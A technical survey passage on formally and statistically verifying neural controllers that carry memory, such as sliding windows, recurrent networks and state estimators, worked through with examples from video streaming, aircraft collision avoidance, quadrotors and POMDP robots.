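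### Windows with related entries

whiRL also verified Pensieve, a controller that chooses the picture quality of a streamed video a few seconds at a time. Its window contains the download times and data rates of the last eight video segments, along with the last quality it chose. That last entry is a stored command, so whiRL requires it to match the previous copy's output. Pensieve's window starts with zeros in every place that has no measurement yet, and Eliyahu and colleagues include this in their starting set.

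They found that Pensieve can stream a whole short video at the lowest quality even when the connection is fast. This failure occurred at every length they tested, from two to eight decisions. They also checked whether Pensieve can keep choosing higher qualities when the connection is slow, and found no case of this over the same lengths. The longest of these checks took about an hour.

Amir and colleagues then proved, in about 20 minutes, the related requirement that Pensieve does not choose the highest quality on a slow connection. Their formulation gives all eight past downloads the same duration, which ranges from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, so there are 111 constant histories. The proof does not cover connections whose speed varies within the window, and the Aurora results suggest that such variation can matter.

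The entries in Pensieve's window are also related to one another. A segment's data rate is its size divided by its download time, and Marabou does not support dividing one varying quantity by another. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the problem by holding one of the two constant. They recommend that designers leave redundant inputs out of the window. A robot's window can have the same problem if it stores both raw and derived quantities, such as a wheel's speed and the slip computed from it.

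Some entries may not matter for a given requirement. whiRL 2.0 lets the user remove inputs from the check, so that they can take any value. If the requirement still holds, the proof is valid for the original controller and shows that those entries are irrelevant to the requirement. If the check finds a violation, it may be spurious, and the analyst has to restore the inputs. For a 50-step window, a proof that needs only the latest five observations would involve far fewer variables.

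### Larger ranges of histories

The excellent and poor conditions cover only small parts of Aurora's input space. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) tried to cover much more of it. They compare two copies of the network on slightly different inputs to check whether changing each input by up to 0.01 can turn a clear rate increase into a clear decrease. Two further requirements are that Aurora should not switch from raising its rate to lowering it if more packets arrive, or if delays fall.

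They kept the problem small by using an Aurora network with a window of three decisions, which gives it nine inputs. The short window need not harm performance much, since Aurora's developers found that a window of two worked about as well as one of ten. The new network has 128 units per hidden layer, making it wider than the one in the whiRL studies.

Three different verifiers confirmed that all three requirements held when each of the nine inputs could vary over 70 percent of its range. That region is only 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of the volume of the full input box. When the inputs could vary over their full ranges, a MILP solver found violations of all three requirements, while the other two verifiers reached their ten-minute limit.

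This analysis covers a single decision, so there are no successive windows to link. It also includes histories that Aurora's own decisions would rarely or never produce, so a counterexample may be unrealistic. Zangooei and colleagues suggest excluding such a counterexample by adding constraints between the entries, for example to rule out windows in which a measurement rises steadily. A proof that uses these constraints is sound only if the closed loop can't produce the excluded histories, so it isn't enough for them to be rare.

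Verification can also guide training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) trains a congestion controller whose input is a window of past network statistics. At each training step, a verifier passes a box of possible inputs through the network and measures how far the outputs extend beyond the permitted range. The controller receives more reward when this distance is smaller. A yes-or-no result would be much less useful, because an untrained controller almost always fails verification.

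Controllers trained this way had 95th-percentile delays up to 78 percent lower than those of the original controller, Orca, with similar use of the available capacity. The certificates hold on large parts of the input space but not all of it, and they cover only the neural network's decisions. In Orca, the network multiplies the output of a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, by a factor between one quarter and four. Cubic stores its own variables from one step to the next, so a closed-loop proof would have to include that memory too.

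### A collision avoidance system with nine memory values

When memory has only a few possible values, a verifier can keep a separate set of plant states for each. VerticalCAS, a standard test case, is an aircraft collision avoidance system that stores its last advisory, like the neural version of ACAS Xu described earlier, but it gives only vertical advice. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the 12 benchmarks in that year's round of an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers.

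The system has nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong climb or descent, and nine ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory. Every network has five hidden layers of 20 units. Let d be the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own, v one's own climb rate, τ the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and a the pilot's acceleration. Once a second, the network for the old advisory gives each of the nine options a score, and the option with the highest score becomes the new advisory. The pilot responds, and the plant moves on:

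d′ = d − v − a/2,  v′ = v + a,  τ′ = τ − 1.

(The competition report prints the last equation with a plus sign, but its description and plots have τ counting down.)

The joint state consists of three continuous variables and one of nine advisories. If the same advisory has the highest score throughout a set of plant states, only one network can come next for the whole set. Otherwise the verifier must split the set, or at least follow it through every network that could come next. Most advisories also let the pilot choose among three accelerations, so ten steps can involve up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of responses even if only one advisory is possible at each step.

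The benchmark requires at least 100 feet of vertical separation after each of the first ten seconds, whatever the pilot chooses. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending at one of four rates. Because the number of possible responses is hard to handle, the rules let tools fix the pilot's behaviour, so that the pilot either always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

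| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| −25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Of the four competing tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained all eight results, JuliaReach obtained the four in the middle column, and immrax has none for this benchmark. The computation was easy, with no result taking more than 0.4 seconds, but the problem was hard to express. CORA did not support several controllers in discrete time and JuliaReach had no native support for this setting, so both teams wrote custom algorithms. CROWN-Reach checked at each step that only one advisory was possible, which avoided splitting.

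The pilot's choice of acceleration affects how close the two aircraft get. Suppose one aircraft is 129 feet above the other and descending at 22.5 feet per second when the system advises against descending. With the middle acceleration for that advisory, about 9.4 feet per second squared, the separation falls to 102.8 feet and then grows. With the weakest permitted acceleration, about 8.05, it falls to 97.7 feet. This agrees with the second row of the table.

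The results also answer most of the original question, in which the pilot may choose freely. A violation under one fixed strategy also violates the original requirement, so the requirement fails for three of the four initial rates. For −19.5 the question remains open, because the pilot could mix the two successful strategies in many ways that the results don't cover. Always accelerating towards the other aircraft may not be the worst behaviour, since it can also change the next advisory.

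The violations are not near mid-air collisions, which require the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well as 100 feet vertically. The countdown τ starts at 25 seconds and is still at 15 when the analysis ends, so the aircraft remain horizontally separated throughout. This also means that the successful proofs stop 15 seconds before the most dangerous moment.

### Extracting a finite controller from a recurrent one

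A GRU's hidden state can take far too many values to list, but a smaller controller may be able to imitate the GRU. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent policy in simulation and then extract a finite-state controller from it, which has a finite set of memory nodes. At each step, the controller uses its current node n and the observation z to choose an action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and a new node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z).

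The method extracts the controller from samples of the policy's behaviour without examining the weights, so it works for any type of network. One version uses Alergia, an existing algorithm for learning automata from data. The other trains a second network whose memory can take only a limited number of values, which gives control over the controller's size.

The plant is a POMDP with finitely many states and known transition probabilities T. Connecting it to the finite-state controller gives a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Its states are pairs of a plant state s and a node n, and a step from (s, n) to (s′, n′) has probability

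η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a),

where z is the observation in state s. A model checker, a program that analyses such chains, can then compute the probability of reaching a goal or an unsafe state. This number has no sampling error, and it can cover unlimited time.

Suppose a robot sees an arrow at the start of a corridor and has to turn that way at the end. It misreads the arrow with probability 0.1, and the extracted controller stores the opposite of what it read with probability 0.05. The robot turns the wrong way if exactly one of these errors occurs, which has probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. If the permitted limit is 0.12, the controller violates it. A single wrong turn doesn't show this, because a controller that meets the limit can also turn the wrong way sometimes. The counterexample is therefore a set of runs that end in a wrong turn and whose probabilities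 add up to more than 0.12.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu use counterexamples of this kind to improve a recurrent policy. They restrict the policy to finitely many memory values, connect it to the POMDP and check the resulting Markov chain. If the requirement fails, they use the counterexample to find the states and decisions that contribute to the failure, generate new training data for these, retrain the network and repeat the process. In the corridor example, retraining can't prevent the robot from misreading the arrow, but it could remove the storage errors and reduce the failure probability to 0.1. Marzari and colleagues classify this method's guarantee as probabilistic. The probabilities come from the plant model and the controller's random choices, whereas in a statistical guarantee the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cases.

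Hudák and colleagues use a similar loop when the plant model is uncertain. They start with a finite family of POMDPs and search for the one on which the extracted controller performs worst. They add that POMDP to the training set, continue training the recurrent policy and extract a new controller. The final guarantee applies to the worst member of the family. If the family represents a robot with several possible payloads, for example, the guarantee does not cover payloads between those values.

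The guarantee applies to the extracted controller and not automatically to the recurrent network it imitates. For example, suppose an extracted version of the memory from the earlier two-variable loop, h′ = 0.5h + 0.5x, rounds h to the nearest multiple of 0.5 after each step. If the reading stays at 0.4, the original memory goes from zero through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 and approaches 0.4. The extracted memory computes 0.2 and rounds it to zero at every step, so it remains at zero. More nodes would reduce the difference, but a proof for the original network would still need a bound on it.

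As with a certified copy of RAPTOR, the simplest solution is to install the extracted controller itself, as Hudák and colleagues intend. Their controllers outperformed those from existing POMDP solvers on problems with large state spaces, so the extracted controller need not be a poor one. For a physical robot, the finite plant model is a greater obstacle. Dividing each of a quadrotor's twelve state variables into only ten intervals gives 10¹² plant states, before counting the controller's memory. The model would also have to account for every motion possible within each interval, or the guarantee would not apply to the continuous plant.

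## Estimators inside the loop

Many flight controllers run a Kalman filter on the sensor readings and pass its estimate x̂ of the plant state to a feedforward network. The network has no memory, so any verifier for feedforward networks can analyse it. But the filter carries x̂ from one step to the next, so a closed-loop proof has to cover x̂ too.

An analyst can treat the estimator in three ways:

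- Assume a fixed bound on the estimation error. The filter then drops out of the analysis, and what remains is a memoryless controller with a noisy input, which methods such as that of Everett and colleagues can handle.
- Propagate the plant state and the estimate together, as one joint state, over a fixed number of steps.
- Prove that plant and estimator are stable together, using one Lyapunov function for both.

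The treatment that assumes a bound on the error takes the least computation, but someone has to justify the bound. The other two derive the error from the equations of the loop.

### An example where the coordinates decide

Take a plant with one variable x and a sensor that reads x + v, where the noise v is at most 0.1 in size. The estimator is an observer, which predicts and corrects like the fixed-gain Kalman filter described earlier, here with a gain of 0.5:

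u = −0.5x̂,  x′ = x + u,  x̂′ = x̂ + u + 0.5(x + v − x̂).

Substituting u gives x′ = x − 0.5x̂ and x̂′ = 0.5x + 0.5v. Suppose a verifier keeps a box in which |x| ≤ X and |x̂| ≤ Y. The smallest box for the next step has

X′ = X + 0.5Y,  Y′ = 0.5X + 0.05.

At each step, these boxes grow by a factor that approaches (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. They include pairs that soon stop occurring when the observer works, such as x = 1 with x̂ = −1, where the controller pushes the plant away from zero.

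Now describe the same loop by x and the estimation error e = x − x̂:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5e,  e′ = 0.5e − 0.5v.

The error no longer depends on x. If |e| ≤ E at one step, the error at the next step is at most 0.5E + 0.05. Over repeated steps this bound approaches 0.1, and the bound on x follows it. The table starts with x between −1 and 1 and an estimate of zero.

| Step | Largest \|x\|, boxes on x and x̂ | Largest \|x\|, boxes on x and e | Largest \|e\|, boxes on x and e |
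|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 4.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 6.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The bounds in the last two columns are exact, apart from rounding. A plant that starts at x = 1 with a sensor that always reads 0.1 too low attains them at every step and settles at x = 0.1, where both the reading and the estimate are zero.

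A box in x and e is a slanted parallelogram in x and x̂, so it keeps x̂ close to x. The network still needs x̂ as its input, but verifiers can compute x̂ = x − e exactly because it is linear. Zonotopes and star sets would follow this linear loop exactly in either pair of coordinates. The choice of coordinates matters for the many methods that put a box around the joint state or cut it into smaller boxes.

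Suitable coordinates don't always exist. In the earlier two-variable loop with an averaging memory, the joint state turns by 45 degrees at each step as it shrinks, and a step-by-step box analysis can't prove that the state converges in any pair of coordinates.

The example also shows the weakness of a fixed error bound. The estimate can be wrong by 1 at the start, so a valid fixed bound must be at least 1, and with that bound the analysis proves only that |x| stays below 1. A bound of 0.1 would give the right final answer, but it is not valid because the initial error can exceed it.

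### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with a bounded error

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes a bound on the estimation error and looks for the worst sequence of errors. Let l(x) be the distance from the unsafe region, negative inside it. The value function W(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the plant reaches between time t and the horizon T under the most harmful errors and disturbances. A starting state is safe when W is positive.

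The computation starts from W(x, T) = l(x) and works backwards in time on a grid of plant states. At each grid point it needs the error e and disturbance d that reduce W fastest, which means minimizing

∇W · f(x, π(x + e), d),

where ∇W is the slope of W in each direction and f gives the plant's velocity. For a simple controller, the minimum has a formula. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues first bound the commands that the network can issue at x under any permitted error, using the verifier α,β-CROWN. They then take the worst command within those bounds, which is sound but somewhat pessimistic.

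In Lin and colleagues' aircraft example, a plane taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the plane's offset and heading from camera images, and a two-parameter formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. The plane's starting state was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68 percent of the errors. Each value function took at most two seconds to compute.

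This leaves little margin. At 99.7 percent the original controller was unsafe, although the analysis found other parameter values that were safe. An error outside the bounds is also much more likely over a whole run than in a single image. If the camera took ten images per second and each had an independent 0.32 percent chance of producing such an error, 47 percent of 20-second runs would contain at least one. A single large error would not necessarily drive the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

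The other example is a rover that drives at 1 metre per second between obstacles in the dark. It tracks its position by visual odometry, which adds up small movements between images, so its error grows until the rover turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues let the error bound grow by 0.1 metres and 0.02 radians for each second since the lights were last on. This elapsed time is the only part of the estimator's memory that the analysis includes. Bounding the neural controller's commands on a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and solving for W took another 20 seconds. They used the result to decide how long the rover could safely drive without lights.

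A separate test with a single obstacle and a fixed error bound compared the Hamilton-Jacobi method with NNV 2.0, which propagates star sets and zonotopes. NNV's set of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi set for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The gap widened because NNV put a box around its set at every step. The Hamilton-Jacobi method avoids this, but it computes a numerical approximation on a grid, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the grid error. NNV ran for about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor.

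Lin and colleagues write that the form x̂ = x + e loses no generality, because the bound on e can always be made large enough to contain every error in deployment. For an estimator with memory, however, the error depends on earlier readings, commands and the initial estimate, so finding a bound that certainly holds may require the joint analysis that the bounded-error assumption was meant to avoid. Under that assumption, the error can also jump from one extreme to the other at any instant, which a real filter wouldn't allow. But including the estimator's state would be hard on a grid, because with 100 points per dimension, the rover's three variables already need a million points, and adding three estimates would raise this to 10¹².

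In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) object that earlier Hamilton-Jacobi work on vision-based controllers could not give a formal guarantee because it relied on a bound chosen by hand. They instead estimate error bounds from data, using different bounds for different regions of the state space because, for example, images may blur at high speed. Their guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

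### One Lyapunov function for plant and observer

Without sensor noise, the worked example has a simple certificate. Let V = x² + 2e². One step gives

V′ = 0.25(x + e)² + 0.5e² ≤ 0.5x² + e² = 0.5V,

because (x + e)² is at most 2x² + 2e². The function V therefore at least halves at every step, and both the plant state and the estimation error tend to zero. No one had to assume anything about the size of the error.

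Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, do the same for nonlinear plants with a neural controller and a neural observer. To their knowledge, it was the first formal guarantee of this kind. Their observer predicts with the plant model f and corrects the prediction with a network φ:

x̂′ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − c(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0).

Here y is the actual reading and c(x̂) is the expected one. The subtraction ensures that a correct estimate stays correct. The controller receives the raw reading as well as x̂, so it can respond differently to two plant states that share the same estimate.

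Yang and colleagues use the plant state and the estimation error as coordinates, as in the worked example but with the sign of e reversed. They train the controller, the observer and V together, and then choose a box B of joint states and a threshold ρ. For every point of B, the verifier has to show that one of two statements holds:

- V is at least ρ, so the point lies outside the region that the certificate covers.
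- The next joint state lies in B, and V has shrunk by at least a fixed fraction κ.

The points of B with V < ρ then form an inductive invariant, and every run that starts there converges to the target. Earlier formulations required V to decrease throughout B. For their quadrotor, Yang and colleagues could always find counterexamples to this stronger condition during training, so they could not have verified it.

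The verifier is α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds of auto_LiRPA with branch-and-bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to set up such problems. The analyst puts the plant, the networks and V into one graph. The verifier then splits the box of states wherever its bounds are inconclusive and processes tens of thousands of smaller boxes in parallel on a GPU.

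Near the target, V and its decrease both tend to zero, so even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail. Li and colleagues therefore tolerate violations of the decrease condition of up to 10⁻⁶ in their introductory example. With κ = 0.1, this proves that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, and convergence from there to the target needs a separate argument.

### What the joint proofs have covered

Yang and colleagues verified two plants with observers. One is a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle. The pendulum's motor can produce at most a third of the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. The other is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must hold its height using six lidar beams with a range of five metres. The networks are small, with two or three layers of eight units each.

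Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, verified larger regions for the same two tasks in less time. Yang and colleagues train on individual counterexamples, which removes the faults those examples expose but doesn't make the final bounds tight. Shi and colleagues instead train on boxes, computing the verifier's bound for each box, adjusting the networks to improve it, and splitting the boxes that still fail. The final verification starts from these boxes instead of the whole region.

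| Plant | Joint dimensions | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Verified volume, Yang and colleagues | Verified volume, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.23 |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Shi and colleagues estimated the volumes. The pendulum figure of 6.26 can't belong to the box that Yang and colleagues list for this torque limit, because that box has a volume of about 2.5. The comparison probably used a larger box.

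For the quadrotor, the volume of the verified region grew by a factor of 164, which in eight dimensions is a factor of only 1.9 in each direction. The box around the region allows height deviations of 10 centimetres, tilts of 36 degrees and estimation errors of half those sizes. The verified region fills about 0.1 percent of this box, up from 0.0007 percent. The fraction is small partly because even an ellipsoid that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 percent of it. Still, the guarantee covers only an aircraft that is already close to level flight and has a nearly correct state estimate.

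The verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes for the lidar quadrotor, about 18 times as many as for a six-dimensional version that receives the true state. An even grid with that many boxes would have about 15 slices per dimension. A full quadrotor with twelve state variables and an observer has 24 dimensions, so a grid with 15 slices in each would have about 2 × 10²⁸ boxes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports regions between 5 and 150,000 times larger than its baselines, but for controllers that receive the true state rather than an estimate.

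Yang and colleagues allow uncertainty only in the initial conditions, so their lidar has no noise. Noise would break the condition they verify. In the worked example, a reading that is off by 0.1 moves a perfect estimate by 0.05, so V rises from zero. A certificate for a noisy loop can require V to shrink only outside a small set around the target, but it must then also show that the loop's state stays near that set after reaching it.

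### Separate proofs for observer and controller

For linear plants, engineers can design the observer and the controller independently, then connect them. This is called the separation principle, and it holds because, as the worked example shows, the equation for e doesn't contain x, so the error dies out whatever the controller does. Nonlinear plants have no such principle in general, because the error may shrink in one part of the state space and grow in another, and the controller determines which parts the plant enters.

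Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, recover it under stronger conditions. With the true state as its input, the controller must make the plant contracting at some rate a. The observer must be contracting at a rate b for all commands and readings, and it must reproduce the plant's motion exactly when its estimate is right. The connected loop is then stable from every starting state, even if the plant is unstable without control. For a target x*,

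|x(t) − x*| ≤ |x(0) − x*| exp(−at) + ℓ |x̂(0) − x(0)| · (exp(−bt) − exp(−at))/(a − b),

where ℓ measures how strongly an error in the estimate affects the plant's motion. If a = b, the last factor becomes t·exp(−at).

The second term matters for safety. Suppose a vehicle starts exactly at its target with an estimate that is off by one metre, and a = b = 1 and ℓ = 2, all per second. The bound then rises to 0.74 metres after one second before it falls. So a stable loop can still hit an obstacle half a metre away. The conditions are also global, so an unstable plant with limited motor power can't meet them.

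Neural observers can also be certified. *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2022) proves that a neural observer and a neural controller are stable together, but this joint result is for a linear plant. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues train larger observers that estimate both the plant state and the combined effect of disturbances and unmodelled forces. They first train on sampled errors, which is fast, and then adjust the weights until they satisfy a matrix inequality that extends the guarantee to all errors.

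This certificate covers the estimation error, not the whole loop. It also assumes a limit on how fast the combined disturbance changes. Part of that disturbance depends on the plant's state, so it changes quickly when the plant moves quickly. The limit is therefore partly an assumption about how the closed loop behaves, which a safety proof would have to establish separately.

### Why Gaussian noise rules out certainty

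The usual theory of the Kalman filter assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. In the worked example, a reading could be off by 100 with a tiny but nonzero probability. The estimate would then jump by 50, and the next command would drive the plant far away. Every state is therefore reachable, so no proof can rule out the unsafe ones. A guarantee can only give the probability of staying safe over a stated number of steps.

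Bounding the estimation error directly gives a much smaller failure probability than requiring every reading to be accurate. Suppose the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.02, so that 0.1 is five standard deviations, and the controller runs for 30,000 steps, or five minutes at 100 steps per second. The chance that at least one reading is off by more than 0.1 is about 1.7 percent. The observer averages its readings, so the error e has a standard deviation of at most 0.0115 if the initial estimate is exact. The chance that e exceeds 0.1 at any point in the run is then below one in a trillion.

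Such tiny probabilities depend on the noise being Gaussian far beyond the range that tests can check. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the filter is optimal only for a linear plant with Gaussian noise, and that these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

*Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) gives a probabilistic safety guarantee for control with a Kalman filter. For any small probability σ and any finite horizon, there is a distance γ such that the estimation error stays within γ at every step with probability at least 1 − σ. The method shrinks the safe region by a margin that depends on γ and adjusts a given controller's commands to keep the estimate inside the smaller region. If the estimate leaves that region with probability at most p, the plant stays safe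 with probability at least 1 − p − σ.

The value of p grows with the horizon. Suppose the method ensures only that the estimate's expected safety margin falls by no more than 0.1 percent per step. For a run that starts with 90 percent of the largest possible margin, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is then 33 percent, before subtracting σ. The real probability may be much higher. In simulations, the method was as safe as an alternative that needs more computation.

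### Gains that change over time

A standard Kalman filter recomputes its gain at every step. For a plant with one variable x′ = x + u, measurement noise of variance R and random disturbances of variance Q, the gain K and the error variance P follow

K = P/(P + R),  P′ = P + Q − P²/(P + R).

Neither formula depends on the readings, so if R, Q and the initial P are known in advance, the whole sequence of gains is known too. A proof over a fixed horizon can then use the known gain for each step, without adding dimensions to the joint state. If Q is half of R, the gain converges to 0.5, so the observer in the worked example is the long-run form of this filter.

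A proof without a time limit has to cover every gain that occurs. This is easy in the worked example, because a gain K turns the error into e′ = (1 − K)e − Kv. For any K between 0 and 1, that is a weighted average of e and −v, so an error of at most 0.1 stays within that bound even if the gain changes at every step. With several variables, however, switching between gains that are each stable on their own can make the error grow.

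A gain that tends to zero causes a different problem. If the engineer sets Q = 0 and starts with P = R, the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so each new reading counts for less. Suppose an unmodelled draught pushes the plant by 0.01 per step. With a fixed gain of 0.5, the draught adds at most 0.02 to the error, but with the shrinking gain it adds about 5 after 1,000 steps, so a stability proof for the fixed gain does not apply to this filter.

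The analysis becomes much larger when the gain depends on the data. An extended Kalman filter, like those on some of the RAPTOR quadrotors, recomputes its matrices around the current estimate, so its covariance P depends on past data and counts as memory. For twelve state variables, P has 78 distinct entries, which raises the joint state from 24 dimensions to 102. The update also inverts a matrix whose entries vary, which is harder to enclose than the products in a GRU. An analyst can avoid this by proving that the gain stays within some range and allowing any gain in that range at every step. This is sound, but it loses the link between the gain and the estimate, just as the boxes on x and x̂ lost the link between the plant and its observer.

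## Statistical guarantees from sampled histories

When sensor noise is unbounded, a guarantee can only give the probability that a controller stays safe. For a Kalman filter, an analyst can derive that probability from the equations of the loop. An analyst can also simulate the loop many times and count the failures. This works for any kind of memory, because the simulation runs the GRU, window or filter as the hardware would, without needing bounds on a hidden state. The result is a bound such as "at most 1 percent violations with 99 percent confidence".

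### Two probabilities in one statement

The 1 percent is the probability that a new run violates the requirement, provided its starting state and disturbances come from the stated distribution. The 99 percent is the confidence level, which limits how often a controller that fails more than 1 percent of the time passes the test by luck.

If a controller fails with probability ε or more, the chance that M independent runs all succeed is at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. To keep this chance below β, the analyst needs

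M ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = β = 0.01, this gives 459 runs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the hidden state or the length of a run. If the RAPTOR quadrotor policy completed 459 simulated five-minute flights of 30,000 steps each without a crash, we could say with 99 percent confidence that its crash probability per flight is at most 1 percent.

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend this kind of test, which also works when some runs fail. The bound is the largest failure probability at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is at least β. Three failures in 1,000 runs also give a bound of about 1 percent.

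The failure rate can depend heavily on the distribution of starting states. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) tested memoryless controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor for a failure rate of at most 1 percent, with 99 percent confidence. They drew starting states uniformly from an ellipsoid around the target. In the quadrotor's twelve dimensions, only one in 4,096 such states is less than halfway from the target to the boundary, so 459 runs would probably include no start close to hovering. A drone that spends most of its time near hover could have a very different failure rate.

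The regions that passed the tests were 6.1 times larger by volume for the cart-pole and 224 times larger for the quadrotor than regions with a mathematical proof for a linear model. The cart-pole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so both factors amount to about 1.6 in each direction. In the tests, policies from standard reinforcement learning methods violated the constraints in 2.6 to 54 percent of runs, even though their learning curves had levelled off.

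Curcio and colleagues retrain a policy that fails the test and then test it again. Each test has a 1 percent chance of passing a bad policy, so over 20 tests the chance of at least one false pass can reach 18 percent. Requiring 757 failure-free runs per test instead of 459 keeps the total chance over 20 tests below 1 percent. The increase is modest because M grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

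### Sampling hidden states with RNN-ProVe

Marzari and Marchesini sample hidden states instead of whole runs. For a given environment state, such as a robot's position on a grid, their method RNN-ProVe estimates what share of the feasible hidden states leads to a forbidden action. It has four steps:

1. While the policy trains, RNN-ProVe records pairs of an environment state s and the policy's hidden state h. The policy explores during training, which makes the recordings more varied.
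2. A small feedforward network learns from these pairs to classify whether the policy can have hidden state h in environment state s.
3. For the environment state of interest, RNN-ProVe draws hidden states uniformly from the whole hidden space and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the policy on each accepted hidden state, together with the matching observation, and reports the share that leads to a forbidden action.

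Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of accepted samples needed. It limits the chance that an average over N independent samples is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2Nε²). Keeping this chance below δ requires

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The total error in the guarantee is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error. In Marzari and Marchesini's worked example, the total may be 5 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence. The classifier is wrong in 1 percent of cases, which leaves 2 points each for the other two errors. Each also gets half of the permitted failure probability, so δ = 0.0005 and

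N ≥ ln(4000) / (2 · 0.02²) ≈ 10,368.

(The paper prints ln(2000) and a result of 10,362, but ln(2000) would give about 9,500.) The classifier's validation set must be equally large. In the smallest task, the classifier accepted about 13 percent of candidates, so getting 10,368 accepted samples would take about 81,000 draws.

Marzari and Marchesini ran tests on the grid navigation task described earlier and on one in which two robots must push a box together. In the box task, the forbidden behaviour is failing to push when in front of the box, and the reported result is for the worse robot. The exact baseline adapts the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues and uses the same classifier. The table shows average violation rates with a million draws, and the stated errors hold with 99 percent confidence.

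| Task | GRU units | Draws without classifier | Exact baseline | RNN-ProVe | Stated error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 1.0 |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 13.4% in 0.02 s | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | 4.9% | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | Not reported | Not applicable | 1.18% in 0.02 s | 1.76 |
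| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | Not reported | Not applicable | 1.73% in 0.05 s | 2.12 |

RNN-ProVe agrees closely with the baseline where both finished, and it is thousands of times faster, although the times evidently exclude training the classifier. In the last three rows the stated error is larger than the estimate, so the result for the 16×16 grid is compatible with any violation rate from zero to 3.4 percent. The averages also hide differences between positions, since the policies on the 8×8 grid were most prone to violations in particular positions near obstacles.

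### Where the guarantee is weaker than stated

The theorem behind RNN-ProVe applies the classifier's error rate on held-out data to the hidden states drawn in step 3. Hoeffding's inequality justifies this only if both come from the same distribution. The held-out examples are a fifth of the classifier's data, which come from training runs, whereas the states in step 3 are drawn uniformly from the whole hidden space. A classifier can separate recorded examples almost perfectly and still be wrong in regions that contain few of them. Marzari and Marchesini don't explain how they produced the infeasible examples. If they drew them uniformly, the mismatch would be smaller.

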